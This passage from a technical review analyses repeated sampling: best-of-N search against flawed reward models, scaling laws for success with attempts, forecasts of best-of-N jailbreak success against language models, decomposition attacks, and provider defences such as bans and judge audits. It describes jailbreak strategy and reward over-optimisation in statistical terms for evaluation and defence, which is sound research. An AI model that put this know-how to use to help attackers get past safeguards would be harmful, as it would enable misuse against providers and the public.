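It tunes N for best-of-N and μ for best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and adds one to get the number of samples. For a third method, soft best-of-N, it tunes λ. This method draws a fixed number of answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the score and λ now controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. At λ = 0 every answer has the same chance, and at very large λ the method almost always picks the top one. With the four scores used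 above and λ = 1, it picks the top answer 43% of the time. The best λ is the one at which, among the answers the search returns, a higher score no longer goes with higher true reward.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested soft best-of-N with a tuned λ on 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt. They set the reward model's score equal to the true reward except at the top of the range, where higher scores meant lower true reward. Even when only the top 5% of scores were reversed in this way, the method achieved about 10% higher expected true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

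A more realistic test used small reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on the preferences of a larger one. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning λ found the peak. In runs where the reward model's scores conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which means not searching. A developer needs some true rewards to tell which situation applies, because the reward model's scores rise in every case.

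### Is best-of-N the wrong method or just badly tuned?

Adam Block, who worked on the paper with Huang, has since co-written a more favourable account of best-of-N, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block judge a search by its win rate against a single draw, using true reward rather than the scorer to decide each win. They measure a reward model by its pairwise error, roughly the share of pairs of ordinary answers that it misorders. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

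Their guarantee has the same two opposing parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the first is the loss from errors, which is at most N times the pairwise error. The second is the share of the better model's answers that the search can't reach because it can make no answer more than about N times as likely. Sriraman and Block prove that every other method faces the same trade-off in the worst case. Their guarantee also becomes uninformative quickly. If the reward model misorders one pair in ten, the guarantee no longer limits the loss once N reaches 10.

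A large N still leads to over-optimisation under this measure, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that returns a random answer from the top 1/M of the N samples. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The loss from errors is at most about M times the pairwise error, however large N becomes. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a drop in performance at large N isn't a concern. They also show that the pessimistic method can do worse than their variant by an arbitrarily large factor when win rate is the goal.

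The two papers' results are mathematically compatible, but the papers disagree about whether the size of a reward is meaningful. Suppose a reference model's answers are all worth 0.5, and a search returns an answer worth 0.51 nine times in ten and one worth 0 the tenth time. The search has a 90% win rate, but its expected reward is 0.459, lower than the 0.5 without it. The worst cases for best-of-N in Huang and colleagues' proofs depend on rare answers with large differences in reward, and such answers barely affect a win rate.

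Sriraman and Block have a good argument for ignoring the size of score differences. Most reward models are trained on comparisons that show which answer is better but not by how much. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect which answer best-of-N picks. For chat or creative writing, a true numerical reward may not exist.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) defend expected reward with a safety example. An answer that opens with a perfunctory refusal and then gives malicious instructions may beat one that gives them outright, but it is still unacceptable. Expected reward is the better measure when a rare disaster matters more than many slight improvements, as it does in most safety work, provided someone can credibly quantify the harm.

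They also calculated the highest expected reward possible at each level of KL divergence and compared several methods with it on safety and summarisation tasks. Best-of-N came close to the limit, while three common training methods fell well short. So when the scorer is accurate, best-of-N is close to optimal even when judged by expected reward. The loss that Huang and colleagues describe comes from errors in the scorer. When rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, win rate and expected reward are equivalent, and both groups agree that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to the best a developer can do.

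### Combining several scorers

One reward model may overrate an answer that another does not, so developers sometimes average the scores of several. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, training on the average approaches the result of training on the true reward as the number of reward models grows, provided that their errors average out to zero. If the models share an error, such as scoring long answers too highly, averaging does not remove it. Reducing error matters most when the optimisation is aggressive, because the gap between training on the true reward and training on a flawed one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with the inverse of the KL penalty.

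*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) gives a formula for how much accuracy is lost when scorers share errors on questions with two possible answers. Suppose each scorer picks the right answer 69% of the time. Ten scorers with independent errors reach 94% together. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, ten reach only 75%, and adding more would never take them past 76%. Adding a second scorer that fails in different ways helps more than adding a dozen near-copies of the first.

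Wang and colleagues' method pools language models as well as reward models and gives each a weight. One of the weights in effect changes the temperature of the reference model. Raising that weight favours answers that are probable under the reference model and counts against the odd, high-scoring answers that reward models tend to misjudge. A weight can also be negative, which makes a reliably wrong scorer useful. They set the weights with an extension of HedgeTune, using a small number of prompts whose true rewards are known. In tests on visual questions and mathematics, this made the search more robust to bad reward models while preserving its performance.

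## Why does success rise so regularly with the number of attempts?

Success at N is the share of prompts on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. It rises smoothly with N, and researchers can often predict the later part of the curve from its beginning. Maths problems and harmful requests produce the same kind of curve.

### The same curve for maths and for attacks

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled open models from 2023 and 2024 up to 10,000 times on each problem. They used five problem sets: two of maths word problems, one of formal proofs, one of competitive programming, and SWE-bench Lite, in which models try to fix real faults in software projects. On SWE-bench Lite they stopped at 250 attempts per problem.

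| Model | Task | Fewer attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH (word problems) | 82.9% at 100 | 98.4% at 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% at 1 | 57% at 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (programming) | 0.02% at 1 | 7.1% at 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% at 1 | 56% at 250 |

Through repetition alone, a weaker model overtook the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite. Some of Pythia's rise on MATH may come from lucky guesses, because the check compared only final answers. But all eight Pythia models failed every CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

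Brown and colleagues also tried to pick the right answer from Llama's samples on MATH, using majority voting and reward models. The method that improved most went from 40.5% correct with 100 samples to 41.4% with 10,000, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample approached 100%.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that making up to 10,000 randomised attempts per request raised the attack success rate to 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released that year.

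Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, put the two sets of results side by side. For most of the models, one formula describes both:

−log(success at N) ≈ a · N^(−b)

The constants a and b vary by model and task. When success is close to 100%, the left side almost equals the failure rate, the share of prompts on which all N attempts fail. The failure rate then follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in N divides it by 10^b. With b = 0.5, ten times as many attempts leave about a third as many failures. A power law appears as a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes.

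Brown and colleagues found their curves less exact than the scaling laws for training, and the formula fit the formal proofs worst. They also noticed that models from one family have curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways. One would expect this if a better model multiplied the success rate on every hard problem by a similar factor, since it would then need proportionally fewer attempts to solve the same share of problems.

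### Why the average falls more slowly than any single prompt

A power law is surprising if attempts are independent, because the chance that all N attempts on a single prompt fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. If each attempt has a probability p = 0.1 of succeeding, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 divides the chance of failure by about 10^41, whereas a power law with b = 0.5 divides it by about three.

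Attackers often vary the prompt at random on each attempt, but the calculation stays the same because the attempts remain independent and the per-prompt rate p becomes the success rate of the whole randomised procedure. Schaeffer and colleagues checked individual maths problems and harmful requests, and for each one the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts.

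The power law appears only in the average over prompts. Let f(p) be the density of per-prompt rates in a benchmark, so that f describes how many prompts have each value of p. The average failure rate is

F(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). The chance that all N attempts on a prompt fail is about 90% when p is a tenth of 1/N, and less than 0.01% when p is ten times 1/N. So F(N) is roughly the share of prompts with p below 1/N.

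Multiplying N by ten lowers this threshold by a factor of ten. If each such step leaves the same fraction of the remaining prompts below the threshold, the failure rate falls by the same factor each time, and the result is a power law. More exactly, if f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) near zero, then for large N

F(N) ≈ C · Γ(b) · N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in N with exponent b requires a density of this form near zero.

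When b = 1, the density is flat near zero. When b is below 1, the density rises steeply as the success probability approaches zero, so the benchmark contains many nearly impossible prompts and the failure rate falls slowly. The exponent b depends only on the hardest prompts. Doubling the size of a benchmark by adding easy questions would halve the failure rate at large N but leave b unchanged.

### A worked example

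The Beta distribution is a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). Near zero its density is proportional to p^(α−1), so α corresponds to b.

Suppose p follows a Beta(1, 9) distribution across the prompts. The density is 9(1 − p)^8, and the average p is 0.1. The average failure rate is

F(N) = ∫ 9(1 − p)^(N+8) dp = 9/(9 + N)

The table compares this benchmark with one in which every prompt has p = 0.1, and with a third in which p follows a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution. In the third, p also averages 0.1, but most prompts are very hard and a few are very easy.

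| Attempts (N) | Success if every p = 0.1 | Success with Beta(1, 9) | Success with Beta(0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 92% | 41% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.999% | 99% | 53% |

A tester who tries each prompt once can't tell these three benchmarks apart. After 100 attempts per prompt, about one prompt in 38,000 still has no success under the fixed rate, compared with one in 12 under Beta(1, 9) and more than half under Beta(0.1, 0.9).

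Progress slows because the easy prompts drop out first, leaving the harder ones. In the Beta(1, 9) benchmark, the prompts with no success after 100 attempts have an average p of 1/110, or 0.9%, compared with 10% for the full set. Each prompt's chance of success stays the same throughout the test, so the slowdown doesn't mean the model has become more robust.

### How well real prompts fit

Schaeffer and colleagues examined the Pythia models' sampled answers to 128 MATH problems, and records of attacks on commercial and open models that used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. In most cases, the per-prompt success rates had the long tail towards zero that a power law requires. The highest rate in a set was often only 0.01 or 0.1, so they added a parameter for the maximum rate to the distributions they fitted.

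Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports the explanation. The attack's failure rate against it fell faster than any power law. All 159 requests produced a harmful answer within the budget, so the set had no tail of nearly impossible prompts.

The explanation also implies that a power law can't continue forever on a real benchmark. A finite set of prompts has a hardest one, with the smallest p. Once N is well above 1/p for that prompt, almost every other prompt has succeeded, and the average failure rate falls exponentially, as it does for a single prompt. If some prompts have p = 0, the success rate instead levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues, whose forecasts come next, allow for this by adding a parameter for the share of prompts that can never succeed.

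Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart can therefore be misleading. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several problems with the usual method of fitting one. The points on the line all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. An early trend can also hide a later one. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/N + 0.01/N^0.2. The first term dominates up to about N = 10, and a line through the points at N = 1 and N = 10 predicts a failure rate of 0.011% at N = 10,000. The true value is 0.17%, about 15 times higher, because nearly all the failures at that point come from the second term.

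Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each prompt. On maths and jailbreak data, the method tracked a reference of 10,000 samples per prompt much more closely than earlier methods did. Schaeffer and Kazdan worked on both papers, and the second corrects parts of the first. The earlier fit grouped rates into bins in a way that exaggerated the number of very hard prompts. It also used a parameter for the maximum rate, which was critical to a good fit in the first paper but did not improve predictions in the second.

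They also recommend spending most of the samples on the hardest prompts. Learning whether a prompt's p is 0.25 or 0.75 barely helps predict success at N = 1,000, because the prompt will certainly succeed by then in either case. For a simple estimator, they derive the allocation that would be best if the success rates were known in advance. It gives the most samples to prompts with p near 1/(2N). For a forecast at 1,000 attempts, these are prompts that succeed about once in 2,000 tries.

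### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the Beta distribution to forecast attack success. They tested twelve combinations of three automated attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges on the same 159 HarmBench requests. For each combination, they measured 100 attempts per request and predicted attack success at 1,000.

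Putting each request's measured success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N gives unreliable forecasts for hard requests. A request with a true success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. Its measured rate is then zero, so the formula gives no chance of success for any number of attempts, although the true chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%.

Feng and colleagues choose the α and β that make the full set of success counts most likely, so a request with no successes counts as evidence for a low rate, not for a rate of zero. Under a Beta distribution, the average failure rate is exactly

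F(N) = Γ(α+β) · Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) · Γ(α+β+N)]

With α = 1 and β = 9, this reduces to the 9/(9 + N) of the worked example. For large N it falls as N^(−α). Their preferred forecast uses only α and the failure rate already measured at n attempts:

F(N) ≈ F(n) · (n/N)^α

If 100 attempts have failed on 20% of requests and α is 0.5, the forecast failure rate after 1,000 attempts is 20% × 0.316, or 6.3%, for an attack success rate of 93.7%.

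Across the twelve combinations, this forecast missed the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.66 percentage points and at most about 6, compared with an average of 12.04 for the obvious one. It also worked with fewer requests. In a related test, cutting the set from 159 requests to 80 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9.

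The exponent matters as much as the starting rate when comparing attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues also turn the formula round to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for 95% success. In three cases they predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. (Their remark that a small α makes risk grow quickly has the direction backwards. By their own formula, a small α means slow growth and a larger budget.)

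They warn that α and β describe a particular combination of requests, attack, model and judge. A different set of harmful requests can have a different tail, and so a different exponent, even if the model hasn't changed.

### When growth turns exponential

A Beta distribution always includes some prompts with rates arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack can remove them. They write the failure rate after N attempts as

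F(N) ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

Without an attack, or with a weak one, μ is zero and the formula is an ordinary power law. A strong adversarial prompt makes μ positive, and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

Their theorem links μ to the safest prompts in the population. If some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero. If even the safest prompt has an appreciable chance of producing a harmful answer, p has a floor, and for any prompt, the chance that all N attempts fail is at most (1 − floor)^N.

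Suppose an attack adds a floor to the earlier Beta(1, 9) benchmark by raising every p to 0.02 + 0.98p, so that no prompt is below 2%. The failure rate becomes 0.98^N · 9/(9 + N). At N = 1, success rises only from 10% to 11.8%. At N = 100, the floor reduces failure from 8.3% to 1.1%, and at N = 1,000, from 0.9% to about one in 67 billion.

Halder and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models on AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests, with Mistral-7B as judge. The main trends were the same in the paper's wider comparison, which covers models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, two attack methods and the HarmBench requests. Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent clearly away from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo 4.5, stayed close to one. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on the strength of the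 attack relative to the model's safety training.

One explanation for the change uses a model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which possible answers form clusters and some clusters are unsafe. An adversarial prompt acts like a magnetic field that pulls the language model towards the unsafe clusters. A short prompt is a weak field and leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, but under the strong field of a long prompt, every request has some minimum chance of an unsafe answer.

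Halder and colleagues' evidence is mainly the shape of the curves. Their June 2026 summary of the work includes no numerical forecast errors to compare with those of Feng and colleagues, so the evidence for a bend in the data is stronger than the evidence for this formula.

### A drifting exponent

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the fixed exponent and the exponential regime. He ran randomised attacks on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For the two main models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, he used 400 AdvBench requests, fitted his forecasting model on up to 100 random variations of each request, and compared its forecast with a separate run of 10,000.

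Biroli also uses an idea from physics, treating a harmful answer as an escape over a barrier. The height of a request's barrier is −log p, which is 4.6 for a request with p = 1% and 9.2 for one with p = 0.01%. He found that the heights roughly follow a normal distribution across requests, which makes p log-normal. Very small values of p are therefore rarer than under any power law. As N grows, the failure rate falls more and more steeply on a logarithmic chart, though never as fast as an exponential.

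The exponent did rise in his data. On the 3B model, with a judge called Granite Guardian, it rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 between N = 100 and N = 1,000. On the 7B model it rose more slowly, from 0.33 at N = 30 to 0.89 at N = 3,000. With a stricter judge, the 7B model's exponent rose from 0.13 to 0.65 over the same range.

The 7B results are better evidence, although they show a smaller change. On the 3B model, the hardest of the 400 requests had a success rate of about 1 in 110, so beyond about N = 100 the curve increasingly reflects that single request. On the 7B model, no single request accounted for more than half of the failure rate until N passed 5,000, so one request can't explain the drift.

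The exponent drifts more slowly when the barriers vary more in height. In Biroli's formula, the exponent at large N grows roughly as log N divided by the variance of the heights. The standard deviation was 0.55 on the 3B model and 1.76 on the 7B model, so the exponent should rise about ten times as fast on the 3B model. A wide spread in heights therefore makes a log-normal distribution look like a power law over a considerable range. The spread also depends on the attack. With weaker random variations, the standard deviation on the 3B model rose to 1.60.

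Biroli measured errors in the logarithm of the failure rate, so an error of 0.3 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of two. He fitted the Beta method of Feng and colleagues to the same data.

| Model and judge | Biroli's model | Beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, stricter judge | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stricter judge | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

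On the 7B model with Granite as judge, the Beta forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9 and Biroli's by a factor of about 1.2. Biroli's advantage grows the further ahead the models forecast. On the 3B model with Granite, the two were equally accurate up to about N = 300. Biroli's model also did better on requests it had not seen. When each model was fitted to half of the requests with the stricter labels, Biroli's predicted the other half to within 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta distribution.

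These results don't contradict the small errors that Feng and colleagues report, because the two papers measure error differently. In one of the twelve combinations, Feng and colleagues predicted 99.71% success and measured 99.97%. The error is only 0.26 percentage points, but the predicted failure rate was about ten times too high. In nine of the twelve combinations, the forecast was below the measured success rate. A rising exponent would cause this, but so could a set of only 159 requests, since the average must eventually turn exponential.

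Biroli uses the same fact to explain the reported exponential growth. When he calculated the failure rate for random subsets of his requests, each subset followed the smooth curve until its hardest request accounted for most of the remaining failures, and then fell exponentially. The change came later in larger subsets. He concludes that the exponential part comes from the limited size of the prompt set and would disappear in a large enough population.

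### What data would settle it

The accounts differ on how many prompts have extremely low success rates. They lead to different predictions about what happens as a tester repeatedly lowers the threshold for p by a factor of ten.

| Account | Share of prompts below the threshold | Failure rate at large N |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Falls by the same factor each time | Power law |
| Biroli | Falls by a larger factor each time | Faster than any power law |
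| Halder and colleagues, strong attack | Reaches zero at the floor | Exponential |
| Some prompts can never succeed | Stops falling | Levels off above zero |

Existing prompt sets are too small to distinguish the first two accounts. In Biroli's fit for the 7B model with Granite, 45% of requests have a per-attempt success rate below 1%, 7.7% below 0.1% and 0.3% below 0.01%. The share falls by a factor of 6 and then by a factor of 25. Under a power law, it would fall by a factor of 6 both times, and the last figure would be 1.3%. In a set of 400 requests, this is the difference between one request and five. Four of the 400 requests in Biroli's run resisted all 10,000 attempts, which is compatible with either account. A set of 10,000 requests would contain about 31 with a rate below 0.01% under Biroli's fit and about 131 under a power law.

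Such a test needs many attempts as well as many requests. If a request has produced no success in 10,000 attempts, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 0.03%. Giving 10,000 requests 10,000 attempts each would take 100 million samples. A tester could avoid most of them by stopping early on the easy requests, as Kazdan and colleagues advise.

To test the exponential regime, someone would have to run Halder and colleagues' strong adversarial prompts on prompt sets of increasing size. The bend in the curve will stay near the same N if the attack creates a real floor, but move to larger N as the set grows if the bend comes from having too few prompts. Biroli saw it move in his subsets, but he used random variations and says his model doesn't cover attacks that refine a prompt over many steps. Biroli and Halder's group could each be right about the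 kind of attack they studied.

Humans would also need to check the judge in this test, because a judge that wrongly flags a fixed share of safe answers also puts a floor under the measured success rate. A human audit of Biroli's 3B run found that only 14% of the answers Granite flagged were harmful.

Finally, the tests would have to include stronger models. Biroli left out frontier systems because he lacked the computing power and the developers' terms of service forbid such attacks, so the developers are best placed to run them. The reason success rises so regularly affects how they should interpret a forecast from a small test. A power law fitted to the first hundred attempts will underestimate the success rate of an attacker with ten thousand if the exponent rises or p has a floor, but it will eventually overestimate success if some requests can never succeed.

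## Is an attacker's search the mirror image of a defender's?

In the formulas, best-of-N and worst-of-N differ only in the sign of the score. The formulas assume that both searches use the same prompt, return a single answer and cost the same per sample. A real attacker and the provider, the company that runs the model, differ in all three respects.

### One success is enough

A user of a best-of-N system sees only the highest-scoring answer, while an attacker who sends the same request N times sees all N answers. The attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful answer is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single answer is harmful. A developer's search returns a harmful answer that often only if its scorer ranks harmful answers above all others.

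Failures also have different consequences for the two sides. When a developer's search picks a bad answer, the user receives it. An attacker who gets 99 refusals before a harmful answer has lost only the time and money spent on the failed attempts.

The provider also faces many attackers at once. Suppose each attempt at a request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. One person who makes 100 attempts has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, but if 1,000 people make 100 attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If that person publishes the answer, the others can use it without succeeding themselves.

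### The attacker also picks the prompt

A developer's search takes the user's prompt as given. The developer can add standing instructions, but these have to suit every user. An attacker can tailor a prompt to one request and drop any wording that fails. Feng and colleagues describe each attempt as three random steps: the attacker draws a prompt, the model draws an answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The provider controls only the second step.

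A single good prompt can matter more than a long list of weak ones. If a hundred prompts each succeed 0.1% of the time, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one works. Replacing one of them with a prompt that succeeds half the time raises that chance to 55%.

Results depend on how an attacker arranges the attempts as well as how many there are. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attack methods on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. On one model, a method that revises its prompt each round succeeded on 64% of requests when it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each. A method with a fixed template got one answer per request and succeeded on 32%. When the researchers allowed each method at most five answers per request, the first method's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The limit gave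 the first method fewer answers and also cut its starting points from five to one, so the experiment can't show which change hurt it more.

Some misuse doesn't require any single answer to be harmful. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, collected 50 hard biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. Jailbreaks raised this to at most 18.7%, while splitting each task into several harmless-looking questions raised it to 50.6%. This kind of search can succeed even when the per-prompt rate of harmful answers is zero, in which case a filter that checks one answer at a time has nothing to reject.

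### The provider controls the attempts

Every attempt to attack a hosted model passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can limit attempts, charge for them, record them and look for patterns across them. A developer searching for a better answer has no opponent who can do these things.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure these obstacles in the attacker's time. They propose that a provider hire a red team to attack its safeguards and get answers to a set of harmful requests. The provider plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. A second team measures how long it takes to get round an account ban, and the provider adds that time for every ban the first team would have received. The provider also uses a model to estimate how many amateurs (people with little expertise and less than $30,000)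 would spend that long.

Suppose a request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the provider bans an account after ten failures, and each new account takes two hours to set up. An attacker then needs, on average, about 100 accounts and 200 hours of setup to succeed once. Without bans, a script could make 1,000 attempts in an afternoon.

The provider in this proposal also pays for reports of new jailbreaks, buys them on black markets when they become cheap enough for an amateur to afford, and retrains its models and classifiers on them every 24 hours. Each attempt's chance of success therefore falls during a long search, but the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that it stays constant. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical provider, so their argument shows what a company would need to measure, but not how well any real company performs.

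Bans are common. Anthropic (2026) reports on its transparency page that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June. The figure covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and Anthropic doesn't say how many cases involved jailbreaks. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 (about 11%) succeeded. Bans also obstruct safety research. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, left out commercial models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions.

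To catch misuse spread over many questions, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues propose that providers track each user's requests over time and block the user once there is enough evidence of misuse. An attacker can switch accounts, though identity checks make this slower and riskier. A provider can also compare requests across accounts. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that judging similar queries as a group stopped several standard attacks, including best-of-N, but that attackers who adapted to the defence could get around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that some groups use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, so each company's logs contain only part of the pattern.

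### Many attempts against a flawed judge

Attackers' and defenders' searches both rely on an imperfect scorer. Best-of-N favours answers that the reward model overrates. Repeated attempts similarly inflate measured attack success, because testers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the N answers to a prompt, and a single mistaken flag is enough.

Suppose a prompt never produces a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. If these errors are independent, the judge flags at least one of N answers with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f = 1% and N = 100, this probability is 63%.

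| Attempts (N) | Safe prompts flagged if f = 1% | If f = 0.1% | If f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 9.5% |

If a fifth of the prompts in a test yield a harmful answer within 100 attempts and the rest never do, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will inflate the attack success rate from 20% to 71%. To miscount only 1% of the safe prompts, the judge can wrongly flag only one safe answer in 10,000.

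These figures are the worst case for a given average error rate. A judge that misreads every answer to 1% of the prompts and no other answers inflates the result by at most one percentage point, however many attempts the tester makes. Real judges probably fall between these two cases, so testers need to measure errors after the whole search as well as on single answers.

In their October study, Nguyen and colleagues showed how far judges can disagree. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023, 100 times without changing the wording. Their keyword judge counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The other two judges were a trained classifier and a language model that rated how specific and convincing an answer was.

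| How success was decided | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword judge | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with a rubric | 0% | 50% |
| Informal check by hand | – | About 42% |

The keyword judge counted some incoherent text as a success because it happened to contain words from the request. Even if every answer were safe, an error rate of only 5% per answer would give the judge about a 74% chance of flagging all 50 requests. The hand check was informal, and the paper doesn't fully specify which answers each judge saw, but the check suggests that repetition alone produced real failures on many requests that the model had refused the first time.

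Changing the judge can change which attack looks most dangerous, because the judges differ in more than strictness. Across all three models, an attack method based on translation scored 96.0% with the keyword judge, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the rubric. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. But a method based on fiction scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the rubric.

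### Checking the flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated judges with human labels on about 6,600 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. In one comparison of the attacks, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correcting for false positives. Even when the judges agreed, they weren't reliably right, just as several reward models can share an error.

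People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, so the near-chance accuracy applies to doubtful cases. The judges would do much better on the plain refusals that make up most of a large test. But the doubtful cases are the ones that matter for repeated sampling, because a search stops at the first answer the judge flags.

The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before counting a success. With a false-positive rate of 1% and N = 100, requiring five flagged answers cuts the share of safe prompts wrongly counted as broken from 63% to 0.3%. The threshold has to rise with N, because 10,000 attempts on a safe prompt would produce about 100 false flags. Requiring several flags also hides rare failures. A prompt that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time would reach five flags in only about 5% of tests, even though repeated sampling is meant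 to find such prompts. Having a person read the flagged answers avoids this problem, and leaves little to read at N = 100, since a safe prompt produces only one false flag on average.

### Imperfect tests for programs and proofs

Developers met the same problem earlier in programming. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied systems that keep generating programs until one passes a set of automatic tests (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024). They used the short tests from two public benchmarks to accept programs, and much longer tests to check which accepted programs were correct.

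Resampling can't make an accepted program more likely to be correct. Suppose that on a hard task 0.5% of samples are correct, 1% are faulty but pass the tests, and the rest fail. Two thirds of accepted programs are then faulty, however many samples the search takes. Weaker models produced more of these false passes, so some couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, with any amount of sampling.

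The share of faulty programs among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks dropped out first and false passes were more common on the hard ones that remained. Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each faulty one a penalty. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computing power. When the penalty was high enough, it was better not to try. For some models false passes rose more slowly, and the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low.

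The models are old now, but the argument about imperfect tests doesn't depend on them. Proof checkers are the exception, but they only work on formal proofs. For informal mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic and manual marking at every N, and more false positives on harder problems.

### Can the attacker recognise a correct answer?

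The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* recorded whether the model was willing to help, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful. An attacker who wants to use the instructions also has to know whether they would work.

Suppose the model complies with a request 2% of the time, and 30% of the complying answers are correct. An expert attacker can read all the complying answers and keep a correct one. A novice can recognise compliance but not correctness, so must pick a complying answer at random.

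| Attempts | At least one complying answer | Novice ends up with a correct answer | Expert ends up with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 87% | 26% | 45% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 30% | 99.8% |

The novice's chance never exceeds 30%, for the same reason that resampling can't make up for a programmer's poor tests. Attack success at N corresponds to the second column, and it overstates how much a novice gains from the search.

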